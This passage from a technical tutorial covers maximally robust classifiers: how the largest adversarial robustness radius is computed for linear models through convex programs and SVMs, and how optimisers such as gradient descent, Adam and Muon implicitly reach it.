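A mislabelled point surrounded by five correctly labelled ones has a connection to each of them, so deleting it removes all five connections. This is why the method tends to pick out labelling errors. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm efficiently finds the smallest set of points to delete. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many points as necessary.

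*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) gives conditions under which pruning the data and then training a nearest-neighbour method approaches the best possible robust accuracy at r as the data grow. But someone has to choose r, which brings back the fixed budget. Pruning may also delete correct but unusual examples, and the training radius then no longer covers them.

### Allowing some loss

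Instead of deleting points, we can tolerate some loss on them. Faghri and colleagues define a slack version of the problem, which maximises ε while keeping the average worst-case loss at or below a constant ξ:

$$\max_{f\in\Phi}\;\Big\{\varepsilon \;\Big|\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)\le\xi\Big\}$$

For linear models they use the hinge loss, which is zero for a score margin z of at least 1 and equals 1 − z below that. With the dual-norm formula for the worst perturbation, the condition becomes

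$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\,\big]_+\le\xi$$

where [·]₊ replaces negative values by zero.

Faghri and colleagues set this version aside for two reasons. It replaces the arbitrary constant ε with another, ξ. It also puts the norm inside the hinge, which makes the problem harder than the usual one, where a penalty on the norm is added to the loss.

The second difficulty is manageable. For any fixed ε, the left-hand side is convex in w and b, so standard software can minimise it. Convexity is lost only when ε varies too, because the left-hand side contains the product of ε and the norm. Bisection over ε avoids this by solving a short series of convex problems, each with ε fixed.

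The arbitrary constant is a bigger problem. Suppose that 100 training points lie on a line, with 50 negatives at 0, 49 positives at 1 and one positive at 0.1 that is probably a mislabelled negative. Without slack, the suspicious point limits ε* to 0.05. Solving the slack version with the hinge loss gives these results:

| ξ | Largest ε | Threshold of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.02 | 0.05 | about 0.05 |
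| 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 1 or more | unlimited | none is needed |

A modest amount of slack moves the threshold to 0.5, where it belongs. But the ε that the optimisation returns is a poor measure of robustness. For this same threshold, ε can be 0.20, 0.35 or 0.45 depending only on ξ, while the true radius of the other 99 points is always 0.5. If ξ is 1 or more, a classifier that ignores its input satisfies the condition for every ε, so ε has no maximum. When using slack, it is therefore better to measure the robustness radii of the finished classifier and report those instead of ε.

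### The same idea in decision theory

Maximising the error a decision can tolerate is an established approach outside machine learning. Info-gap decision theory, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate of an uncertain quantity and a minimum acceptable outcome, then picks the decision whose outcome stays acceptable under the largest deviation from the estimate. In our problem, the training inputs are the estimates, correct labels are the acceptable outcome, and ε is the deviation.

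Moshe Sniedovich, the main critic of info-gap, objects that it covers only the neighbourhood of an estimate that may be badly wrong. This objection is weaker than usual for adversarial perturbations, because the threat is a small change to a known input. But it applies fully to new data, as the nearest-neighbour results showed.

Robust satisficing is a more recent, related method. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) describes how it can turn a classical robust problem into a search for the largest set of uncertain values under which a decision still meets a target cost. Another version lets the cost exceed the target in proportion to how far reality departs from the data, and minimizes the ratio of excess cost to departure. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) treats this ratio as a measure of fragility, with lower values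 meaning more robustness.

The usual argument for this approach is that people can name an acceptable target more easily than a size of uncertainty. That is plausible when the target is a budget in dollars, but less so when it is an average hinge loss of 0.06. In practice, the target can be tuned by cross-validation, which means trying several values and testing each on held-out data. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2021) cites experiments on prediction problems in which satisficing with a target tuned this way generally beat robust optimisation with an uncertainty size tuned the same way.

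Tuning the size of the uncertainty set cannot always reproduce the solution that a target gives. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) constructs a problem whose only satisficing solution is not optimal for any size of set. This cannot happen in the strict version for classifiers, because a maximally robust classifier also solves the 0-1 min-max problem at every budget below ε*. The strict version also needs no tuned target, because zero training errors is a natural one, unless the data are too noisy for zero errors to be a sensible goal.

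### The smallest radius against the average radius

Even with clean labels, maximising the smallest radius may be the wrong aim. Wu and Yu argue in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that raising the smallest radius lowers the average radius, which they consider the better guide to robustness. This trade-off appears in the threshold example with one negative at 0 and nine positives at 1. A threshold of 0.1 gives the negative a radius of 0.1 and each positive a radius of 0.9, for an average of 0.82. Moving the threshold to 0.5 raises the smallest radius to 0.5 but lowers the average to 0.5.

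Wu and Yu's clearest evidence comes from a linear classifier trained by gradient descent to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. These data are linearly separable, and theory predicts that the smallest radius will approach its maximum. The smallest radius did rise throughout training, while the average radius dropped sharply in the first few passes over the data and then kept falling. Wu and Yu report the same pattern for six other models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, from multiclass linear classifiers to convolutional networks. They add that overfitting cannot explain the pattern, since the test error never rose and the pattern also appeared on test images.

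The evidence from these further models is weaker. Wu and Yu count the distance as negative for a misclassified example, so if a model still makes training errors, a rising minimum distance only means that its worst error is getting less severe. The training radius in our sense stays at zero. For the networks, they also had to estimate the distances, using random samples of the gradient on 500 images.

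For a network with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, training with a term that rewards a larger average margin raised the estimated average ℓ2 radius from 0.17 to 0.54. Accuracy under a PGD attack at 0.4 rose from 10.0% to 35.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 54.0% to 50.4%. But a simpler penalty, which only limits how fast the output can change, raised the average radius to 0.45 and accuracy under attack to 32.6%. The new method includes a similar penalty, so most of the gain probably comes from that part.

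Some of the results for convolutional networks also look doubtful. The ordinary MNIST network kept 87.5% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 2. If that were its true robust accuracy, the average radius would have to be at least about 1.7, but the estimate was 1.01. Either the estimate is much too low or the attack missed many perturbations that cause misclassification.

Wu and Yu note that the two aims need not conflict on a highly symmetric dataset. The threshold example also shows a weakness of the average. If errors count as negative distances, a threshold of −1 misclassifies the negative example but still has an average of 1.7, and moving the threshold further left raises the average without limit. Wu and Yu cap the reward for each example, partly to stop such extreme values from dominating.

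An attacker needs only one wrong prediction, which is a security argument for using the minimum radius rather than the average. A classifier with an average radius of 0.82 guarantees protection only up to 0.1 if the attacker can pick an example with that radius. This argument is strongest when the inputs that need protection are the training inputs or close copies of them, and someone has checked their labels. It is weaker for a system that mostly handles new inputs, because the attacker can then choose an input too far from every training example for even the largest training radius to cover.

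## Linear models: computing the largest radius exactly

For a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, finding the largest training radius takes no attacks and no trial budgets. It is a convex optimisation problem, which means that it has no local optimum worse than the best solution, and standard software solves it to high accuracy. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) derive this in *Robust Optimization*, the book behind the definition of a maximally robust classifier. Faghri and colleagues restate it as an equivalence between three problems, which holds for linearly separable data and any norm:

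$$\text{Largest radius:}\quad \max_{w,b}\{\varepsilon \mid y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta)+b)>0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

$$\text{Maximum margin:}\quad \max_{w,b}\{\varepsilon \mid y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge\varepsilon \;\text{ for all } i,\;\; \|w\|_*\le 1\}$$

$$\text{Minimum norm:}\quad \min_{w,b}\{\|w\|_* \mid y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1 \;\text{ for all } i\}$$

Equivalence here means that a solution of one problem becomes a solution of the others once we multiply w and b by a suitable positive number.

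### Removing the perturbation, then removing ε

The largest-radius problem is awkward because each training example has infinitely many constraints, one for every δ. The proof first gets rid of δ and then of ε:

1. If the constraint holds for the worst perturbation, it holds for all of them. By the definition of the dual norm, the worst perturbation of size ε takes ε‖w‖⁎ off the score margin. The constraint becomes y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖⁎, and δ has disappeared. Each training example now has a single constraint.
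2. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number multiplies both sides of this inequality and leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, so we can choose the scale. Setting ‖w‖⁎ = 1 gives the maximum-margin problem.
3. Choosing the scale so that ε‖w‖⁎ = 1 instead turns the right-hand side into 1. Now ε equals 1/‖w‖⁎, so the largest ε comes from the smallest ‖w‖⁎. This is the minimum-norm problem, and ε has disappeared too.

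The strict inequality becomes "at least" along the way. This changes nothing except that the optimum is now attained, at ε* itself. The training radius of the solution is

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{1}{\min \|w\|_*}$$

Step 1 needs a score that is linear in δ, so the proof does not carry over to neural networks.

Step 2 sets ‖w‖⁎ to exactly 1, but the maximum-margin problem relaxes this to ‖w‖⁎ ≤ 1 because the set of vectors with norm exactly 1 is not convex. On separable data, the relaxation doesn't change the solution, since scaling a shorter w up to norm 1 always increases ε.

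The relaxation matters when the data are not separable. The minimum-norm problem then has no solution, and a solver will report that the constraints are infeasible. The maximum-margin problem still has the useless solution w = 0, b = 0, ε = 0. An exercise in Yu's (2024) lecture notes, *Support Vector Machines (SVM)*, is to prove that the maximum is zero exactly when the data are not separable, so solving the problem also tests for separability. Faghri and colleagues remark that maximum-margin classification doesn't require separable data because ε can be negative. That is only true if ‖w‖⁎ must equal 1, which makes the problem non-convex. Mangasarian (1997) studied a related problem with the same kind of norm constraint, minimising the total distance of misclassified points from the boundary. This problem can be solved with two linear programs per feature for ℓ1 distances, but a related decision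 problem is NP-complete for every other p-norm.

### Which program to solve

The minimum-norm problem is the easiest of the three to give to a solver, because it contains neither δ nor ε. The attack norm determines its type:

| Attack norm | Quantity to minimise | Type of program |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ½‖w‖₂² | quadratic |
| ℓ∞ | ‖w‖₁, the sum of absolute weights | linear |
| ℓ1 | ‖w‖∞, the largest absolute weight | linear |

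Squaring the ℓ2 norm makes the objective quadratic without moving the minimum. The other two objectives contain absolute values, which a linear program can't handle directly. For ℓ∞ attacks, the usual trick is to add a variable tⱼ for each weight:

$$\min_{w,b,t}\;\sum_j t_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad -t_j\le w_j\le t_j,\qquad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1$$

For ℓ1 attacks, a single t bounds all the weights, and the objective is t.

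Ben-Tal and colleagues observe that protection against ℓ∞ perturbations tends to produce sparse weights, many of them zero, and that the effect grows with the number of features per example. The theory of linear programs explains this, since at least one optimal solution has no more non-zero weights than there are training examples. With 100 examples and 3,072 features, such a solution assigns zero weight to at least 2,972 features.

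All three programs assume that one perturbation size suits every feature. This assumption fails for features such as age in years and income in dollars, so we should first divide each feature by the change we want the classifier to tolerate. If these tolerances also differ between training examples, step 3 fails because the examples no longer share one norm. Ben-Tal and colleagues then recommend bisection on ε, which is reliable because each round is a convex problem.

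### One example in three norms

Suppose the training set has a positive example at (4, 3) and a negative one at (−4, −3), and the classifier has no bias. By symmetry, both examples have the same score margin, 4w₁ + 3w₂, and dividing it by the dual norm of w gives the training radius. For w = (4, 3), the margin is 25, and the dual norms are 5 for ℓ2 attacks, 4 + 3 = 7 for ℓ∞ attacks and 4 for ℓ1 attacks. Dividing 25 by each norm gives the radii in the first row of the table.

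| Weights | Radius, ℓ2 attack | Radius, ℓ∞ attack | Radius, ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 5 | 3.57 | 6.25 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 4.95 | 3.5 | 7 |

A different classifier has the largest radius in each column, and no linear classifier can do better. The score margin w·x is at most ‖w‖⁎‖x‖, so the radius cannot exceed the norm of x = (4, 3), which is 5 in ℓ2, 4 in ℓ∞ and 7 in ℓ1. The minimum-norm problem gives the same classifiers at a different scale. For ℓ2 attacks, its solution is (0.16, 0.12), which has norm 0.2, so the radius is 1/0.2 = 5.

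Maximising the radius therefore removes the need to choose ε, but not the need to choose a norm. Choosing the wrong norm reduces the radius only slightly here because there are only two features. Suppose the positive example had 3,072 features, one equal to 10 and the rest equal to 1, and the negative example had the same values with the signs flipped. The best classifier against ℓ2 attacks uses all the features and has an ℓ2 radius of 56.3, but its ℓ∞ radius is only 1.03. The best classifier against ℓ∞ attacks uses only the large feature and has a radius of 10 in both norms. Training for ℓ2 therefore makes the ℓ∞ radius almost ten times smaller than it could be, and training for ℓ∞ makes the ℓ2 radius more than five times smaller.

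The norm also affects whether the solution is unique. For ℓ2, w and b are unique, as a proof exercise in Yu's notes shows, but linear programs can have more than one optimal solution. With examples at (4, 4) and (−4, −4), the weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) both have an ℓ∞ radius of 4, while their ℓ2 radii are 4 and 5.66. A sensible tie-break is to solve the linear program first, then minimise ‖w‖₂ among its optimal solutions.

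### Checking the answer against the distance between the classes

In the two-point example, the largest radius is half the distance between the examples, which is the closest-pair limit that applies to every classifier. With more points, a linear classifier usually cannot reach that limit. Yu proves that the largest radius for a linear classifier is half the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes, measured in the attack norm. The convex hull of a class is the smallest convex set containing all its points, such as the segment between two points or the filled triangle between three.

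For example, with negatives at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and a positive at (0, 1), the segment between the negatives passes within 1 of the positive in ℓ2, so no linear classifier has a radius above 0.5. The distance between the closest pair of points, 3.16, would allow a radius of 1.58. If the convex hulls of the two classes overlap, the data are not linearly separable, however far apart the individual points are. Overlap is rarely a problem when there are at least as many features as examples, because a linear model can then give almost any set of inputs any scores.

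This result also lets us check someone else's answer without trusting their solver. The training radius of any separating classifier is a lower bound on ε*, and half the distance between any point in one hull and any point in the other is an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, the classifier is maximally robust.

### Support vector machines

The quadratic program for ℓ2 attacks is the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), in the form that Yu credits to Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992). Training a hard-margin SVM on separable data therefore produces a maximally robust linear classifier for ℓ2 perturbations. At the solution, at least one example of each class has a score margin of exactly 1, and these closest examples determine the boundary.

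Most SVM software solves the soft-margin version, which tolerates errors. It minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the weights:

$$\sum_i\big[1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big]_+ + \lambda\|w\|_2^2$$

Ben-Tal and colleagues note that penalising ‖w‖₂ instead of its square gives the same set of solutions as λ varies. They also compare the soft-margin SVM with min-max training at a fixed budget, which puts ε‖w‖₂ inside the hinge. The SVM counts errors only at the training points, whereas min-max training also penalises a point when the boundary cuts through the ball around it. Moving the norm outside the hinge gives an upper bound on the min-max loss, with a penalty of nε‖w‖₂ for n examples.

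*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) showed that training a regularised SVM is exactly equivalent to solving a robust optimisation problem. According to *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011), a penalty of λ‖w‖ corresponds to an attacker who divides one budget λ among all the training examples, instead of having a separate budget for each.

This equivalence can fail on separable data, the case that matters here. The two objectives agree only if at least one example has a score margin of 1 or less, so that the attacker can use the whole budget to raise the loss. Non-separable data always contain such an example. With the points (4, 3) and (−4, −3) and λ = 1, the penalised objective has a single minimum at the weight vector (0.16, 0.12), which is the hard-margin solution. Under the shared budget, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (4, 3) both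 have zero worst-case loss, so the robust problem does not identify the classifier with the largest radius.

With hard constraints, the maximally robust classifier is the same whether or not the examples share a perturbation budget, because the attacker needs only one error and can use the whole budget on one example.

### What to do about the bias

A perturbation changes the input and cannot touch b. The bias should therefore stay out of the norm, as it does in all three problems above. Once w is known, the best b puts the boundary halfway between the lowest-scoring positive and the highest-scoring negative:

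$$b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\min_{y_i=+1} w\cdot x_i + \max_{y_i=-1} w\cdot x_i\Big)$$

Some methods and proofs have no separate bias term. Faghri and colleagues suggest either adding a constant feature to every input or subtracting the mean from the data, but neither is exact in general.

If a negative example lies at −1 on a line and a positive one at 10, the best threshold is 4.5, with a training radius of 5.5. If we add a feature that always equals 1 and minimise the ℓ2 norm of the weight vector (w, b), the solution is w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, which gives a threshold of 1 and a radius of 2. The radius shrinks because the norm also penalises the bias, as if an attacker could alter the constant. A larger constant weakens this penalty, and a constant of 10 is enough to give the exact answer here.

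Subtracting the mean works for these two points because their mean is 4.5. With nine positives at 10 instead of one, the mean moves to 8.9. A boundary through the mean then has a radius of 1.1, although 5.5 is still possible. Keeping b as a free variable is safer whenever the solver allows it.

### What the solvers cost

A general-purpose tool is enough for small problems. Faghri and colleagues used CVXPY, a Python library for convex optimisation, on problems with 100 features and at most 100 examples. CVXPY can become very slow with many features. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) tried it on the whole genomes of 504 lines of wheat, and it had not finished after a day. Their own solver took less than five minutes. That was a regression problem with a fixed budget, so the times don't transfer directly to the minimum-norm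 problem, but CVXPY is also slow there when the inputs have very many features.

SVM libraries scale better with features than with examples. According to old documentation for scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, the running time of its quadratic solver grows linearly with the number of features, but somewhere between the square and the cube of the number of examples. Ten times as many examples would take 100 to 1,000 times as long.

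On large datasets, accepting a radius slightly below ε* takes less computation. In theoretical work, the inputs are usually scaled to an ℓ2 norm of at most 1, and the goal is a radius within ρ of the largest. *Fast, Parallel, Query-Efficient Binary Classification* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2026) compares the available methods and adds a faster randomised one. An older baseline is the perceptron, which corrects its weights after each mistake. *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games* (2024) gives its classical bound, which does not depend on the number of examples or features. In the table, N is the number of non-zero entries in the data, and the bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

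| Method | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interior-point methods | at least quadratic in the smaller of the numbers of examples and features | ε* to high accuracy |
| Perceptron | N/(ε*)² | some separating classifier, not the best |
| Standard gradient methods | N/ρ | radius within ρ of ε* |
| Karmarkar and colleagues | N/ρ^(2/3) + 1/ρ² | radius within ρ of ε*, with probability at least 2/3 |

For ρ = 0.001, the last two rows correspond to about 1,000 and 100 passes over the data. The extra 1/ρ² term adds a million operations, far fewer than a single pass over 10,000 inputs with 3,072 numbers each. But ρ has to be well below ε* for the answer to be useful, so data with a small largest radius require a lot of computation for every method in the table except interior-point methods.

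These fast methods handle ℓ2 attacks and a boundary through the origin, although Karmarkar and colleagues note that standard reductions allow a bias. *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (2026) proves the same improvement, from about 1/ρ to 1/ρ^(2/3) passes, for zero-sum matrix games. The ℓ∞ problem without a bias is such a game if we include every feature twice, once with its sign flipped.

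Min-max training of a linear model is also convex, because the dual norm removes the perturbation there too. Each step of Ribeiro and colleagues' classification solver needs one pass over the data and a correction to the weights that takes little compute. The error of the accelerated version falls in proportion to 1/k², where k is the number of steps. A single min-max problem is therefore about as easy to solve as the largest-radius problem, but finding ε* by min-max training requires solving a series of them.

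## Linear models: reaching the largest radius through ordinary training

An optimiser that minimises the ordinary loss, without attacks or constraints, can reach the same linear classifier as the convex programs. On separable data, scaling up a classifier that gets every example right always lowers the logistic or exponential loss, so the weights keep growing and only their direction converges. The loss approaches zero along many directions, and the optimiser's implicit bias determines which one the weights converge to.

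In 2017, Soudry and colleagues proved that on almost all separable datasets, gradient descent converges to the direction of the hard-margin SVM, which has the largest ℓ2 radius. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, extended this result to steepest descent, a family of optimisers. Faghri and colleagues then combined the extension with the equivalence between small weight norms and large radii to find an optimiser that reaches the largest radius for each common attack norm.

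### The steepest-descent theorem

Steepest descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given length of step. The answer depends on the norm that measures the length:

$$\Delta w = \arg\min_v\; \nabla L(w)\cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\|v\|^2$$

Steepest descent with the ℓ2 norm is gradient descent. With the ℓ1 norm it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. With the ℓ∞ norm it is sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

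The theorem covers any separable dataset, any norm, any starting weights and the exponential loss. If the steps are small enough, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\,\min_i \frac{y_i\, w_t\cdot x_i}{\|w_t\|} \;=\; \max_{\|w\|\le 1}\,\min_i\; y_i\, w\cdot x_i$$

The left-hand side is the smallest score margin divided by the size of the weights, and the right-hand side is the largest value that this ratio can have. Call that value γ. A short argument for very small steps shows why the ratio gets there:

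1. Some weight vector u of norm 1 has a score margin of at least γ on every example. Moving along u therefore lowers each example's exponential loss at a relative rate of γ or more, so the total loss falls at a relative rate of at least γ.
2. Steepest descent chooses the best direction for its norm, so it does at least as well as u. After the weights have travelled a distance s, the loss is at most its starting value times exp(−γs).
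3. No single example's loss exceeds the total. Every score margin is therefore at least γs minus a constant.
4. The norm of the weights is at most s plus its starting value. Dividing the margin by the norm gives a ratio that approaches γ as s grows, and by definition it cannot exceed γ.

If several classifiers attain γ, the theorem doesn't determine which one training will approach, but they all have the same training radius. Gunasekar and colleagues note that the result extends to losses with a similar tail, including the logistic loss.

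The step size must stay below both a finite cap and 1/(B²L), where L is the current loss and B is the largest dual norm of any training input. The printed theorem uses the larger of the two limits, but this looks like a misprint, because a high enough cap would then allow any step size. Coordinate descent on the exponential loss is a form of AdaBoost, a classical method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. The limit matters because coordinate descent can converge to a direction that does not have the largest margin if it takes the step that lowers the loss most along the chosen coordinate.

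### Why the norms swap

A linear classifier's robustness radius is the score margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, where "dual" refers to the attack norm. Steepest descent maximises the score margin divided by the optimiser's own norm. The two ratios are the same when the optimiser's norm is the dual of the attack norm, which gives these pairs:

| Optimiser | Norm of the weights in the ratio | Attack norm for which the radius is largest |
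|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ |
| Sign gradient descent | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |

In the earlier example with a positive at (4, 3) and a negative at (−4, −3), the loss always falls fastest along (4, 3), so gradient descent from zero produces weights proportional to (4, 3). The first weight always has the larger gradient, so coordinate descent changes only the first weight and produces (1, 0). Sign gradient descent moves both weights equally and produces (1, 1). These three classifiers have the largest radii against ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks respectively, which are 5, 4 and 7.

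Training with sign steps does not protect a linear model against the best ℓ∞ attack, even though that attack also uses the sign of the gradient. In the earlier example with 3,072 features, one equal to 10 and the rest equal to 1, sign gradient descent gives every feature the same weight. The resulting classifier has an ℓ∞ radius of 1.003, while coordinate descent reaches 10.

The theorem covers linear models without a separate bias term, and adding a constant feature can reduce the radius here, as it did for the convex programs.

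The choice of loss also affects the radius. Squared loss pulls every score towards exactly +1 or −1 instead of letting the scores grow. Suppose there are two positive examples, at (1, 0) and (3, 1), and no bias. The only weights that give both a score of 1 are (1, −2), with an ℓ2 radius of 0.45. The weights (1, 0) have a radius of 1, and gradient descent on the exponential loss approaches their direction. For squared loss and norms other than ℓ2, Gunasekar and colleagues found that the solution steepest descent reaches can depend on the step size.

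### How long it takes

Ordinary gradient descent approaches the theorem's limit very slowly. In the two-point example, suppose training starts from the weights (0.6, −0.8), which are at right angles to (4, 3). With the exponential loss, each step only adds a multiple of (4, 3), so the initial weights remain and stop mattering only once the total added is much larger. As the loss falls, the gradient shrinks and each step adds less.

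The table compares two schedules. One keeps the step size fixed at the largest value allowed at the start, and the other raises it in inverse proportion to the loss.

| ℓ2 radius reached (largest possible: 5) | Steps with a fixed step size | Steps with a growing step size |
|---|---|---|
| 3.54 | about 150 | 5 |
| 4.47 | 22,000 | 10 |
| 4.74 | 3.3 million | 15 |
| 4.85 | 485 million | 20 |

In the last row, the loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ under either schedule. Someone who watched only the loss or the training accuracy would have stopped training long before that point.

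Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, collect the known guarantees and improve several of them. For n examples and T steps, these are upper bounds on the gap between the current normalised margin and the largest one, without constants:

| Method | Gap after T steps |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, original analysis | log n / log T |
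| Gradient descent, growing step size | log n / T |
| Gradient descent, growing step size and momentum | log n / T² |
| Steepest descent, general norm | (log n + log T) / √T |
| Steepest descent, strongly convex norm | log n / T |
| AdaBoost | 1 / √T |

When the bound on the gap is log n / log T, halving it requires squaring the number of steps T. The faster rate for steepest descent requires a strongly convex norm. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are not strongly convex, so only the slower rate applies to coordinate descent and sign gradient descent.

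One way around this is to replace ℓ1 with a nearby norm. Wang and colleagues prove a fast rate for mirror descent, a relative of steepest descent, with any ℓq norm where 1 < q ≤ 2. For 3,072 features, a vector's ℓ1 norm is between 1 and 1.083 times its ℓ1.01 norm, so a classifier with the best ℓ1.01 margin has an ℓ∞ radius within 8% of ε*. However, the constant in the bound, 2/(q − 1) + 2 log n, grows as q approaches 1. With 50,000 examples, it is about 222 for q = 1.01 and 24 for q = 2.

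### Adam and Muon

Most people train with Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. All weights then move by similar amounts, much as in sign gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches the classifier with the maximum "ℓ∞-margin" if the step sizes shrink to zero but their sum is infinite. Here "ℓ∞" refers to the norm of the weights, so this classifier has the largest radius against ℓ1 attacks. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, instead name the margin after the attack norm, so their "ℓ∞-margin" is the one that coordinate descent maximises.

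Practical versions of Adam add a small constant to the denominator (10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch) to avoid dividing by zero. On separable data the gradients shrink towards zero, so this constant eventually dominates the denominator. Adam then divides every gradient by nearly the same number, so it behaves like gradient descent and converges to the classifier with the largest ℓ2 radius instead.

*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) analyzes when this change happens. With a step size proportional to 1/√t and a stability constant c, the steps start to resemble gradient descent after a number of iterations proportional to log(1/c)², which is about 340 for the PyTorch default. But the weights are already large by then, and they still point almost exactly in the direction with the best ℓ1 radius. The number of iterations needed to bring the ℓ2 radius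 a fixed amount closer to its maximum grows as a power of 1/c, and 1/c is 100 million for the default. If the step size falls as 1/t, that number grows exponentially in a power of 1/c. So although training converges to the ℓ2 classifier in theory, a run of normal length will probably stop near the ℓ1 one.

These results assume that every step uses the whole training set. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, converges to the classifier with the largest ℓ2 radius. In general, the classifier Adam converges to in this setting depends on the data. Signum, which takes the sign of an averaged gradient, keeps its bias towards the largest ℓ1 radius at every batch size, so it is the safer choice for reaching that radius.

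The behaviour of Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, also depends on implementation details. Ideal Muon keeps the gradient matrix's singular vectors but sets every non-zero singular value to 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, the largest singular value. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) shows that ideal Muon maximises the corresponding margin. For two classes and inputs in matrix form, the matching attack norm is the nuclear norm, the sum of the perturbation's singular values.

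Practical Muon replaces the exact calculation with five rounds of a polynomial approximation and adds a stability constant of 10⁻⁷. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that with a small enough step size, this version converges to the largest ℓ2 radius, like gradient descent. This happens because, much as with Adam, the update is approximately the gradient times a fixed number once the gradient is much smaller than the constant.

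Wu and colleagues compare ideal and practical Muon on a single positive example, a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Ideal Muon weights the two entries equally, which gives a nuclear-norm radius of 3, while practical Muon weights them 2 to 1, which gives 2.5. Removing the stability constant doesn't reliably restore the ideal behaviour, because with a fixed number of rounds the weights can converge to something other than these two classifiers. Slowly increasing the number of rounds during training restores it for one of the two polynomials they study. The other, used in the original optimiser, also needs a stability constant that changes with the gradient.

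AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam, offers even less control over the final direction. It divides each gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, and Gunasekar and colleagues show that this sum stays bounded on separable data. Early gradients therefore never stop influencing the updates, and the final direction can depend on the starting weights and the step size.

### Changing the architecture instead of the optimiser

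Gradient descent can also reach the largest radius in other norms if we write the same linear function differently. In a two-layer linear convolutional network, the first layer slides a filter across the input, wrapping around at the edges, and the second layer takes a weighted sum. The filter is as wide as the input. The result is still w·x for some w, but gradient descent adjusts the two layers instead of adjusting w directly.

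Gunasekar and colleagues proved in a separate paper that this changes the bias. Under conditions on the step size and on convergence, and for almost all separable datasets, gradient descent minimises the ℓ1 norm of the Fourier coefficients of w. These coefficients describe w as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A little arithmetic makes the result plausible:

1. Gradient descent favours small squared weights in each layer.
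2. In terms of frequencies, convolution is multiplication. To obtain a coefficient of magnitude c in w, the two layers need coefficients a and b with ab = c.
3. The smallest possible value of a² + b² is 2c, when a and b are equal.
4. Adding over all frequencies gives twice the sum of the magnitudes of w's Fourier coefficients, which is an ℓ1 norm.

The dual of this norm is the magnitude of the largest Fourier coefficient, which Faghri and colleagues call the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm. They conclude that the trained network is maximally robust to perturbations with a limit on the magnitude of every Fourier coefficient.

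This limit allows very different perturbations than an ordinary ℓ∞ limit does. Suppose the input has 3,072 numbers and the limit is ε. A change to a single number spreads evenly over all frequencies, so it can be as large as 55ε. Adding the same amount to every number puts the whole change into one frequency, so the amount can be at most ε/55. An ordinary ℓ∞ limit of ε would allow a change of ε in both cases. The guarantee for convolutional networks is therefore strong against changes to a few pixels but weak against a uniform change in brightness.

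Linear convolutional networks with more than two layers are biased towards an even sparser set of frequencies. This bias no longer corresponds to a norm, and the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, so the argument that training reaches the largest radius fails. Fully connected linear networks keep the ordinary ℓ2 bias at any depth.

Tsilivis and colleagues also study an architecture for ℓ∞ attacks, the diagonal linear network, in which each weight is u² − v² and gradient descent trains u and v. Keeping the squares of u and v small is the same as keeping the ℓ1 norm of the weights small, so the network behaves like coordinate descent while updating all its weights at once. The proof again guarantees only a stationary point, although they expect a stronger result to hold.

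### Adding a penalty and shrinking it

A third route is to add the norm of the weights to the loss:

$$\hat w(\lambda) = \arg\min_w\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(y_i\, w\cdot x_i) + \lambda\|w\|$$

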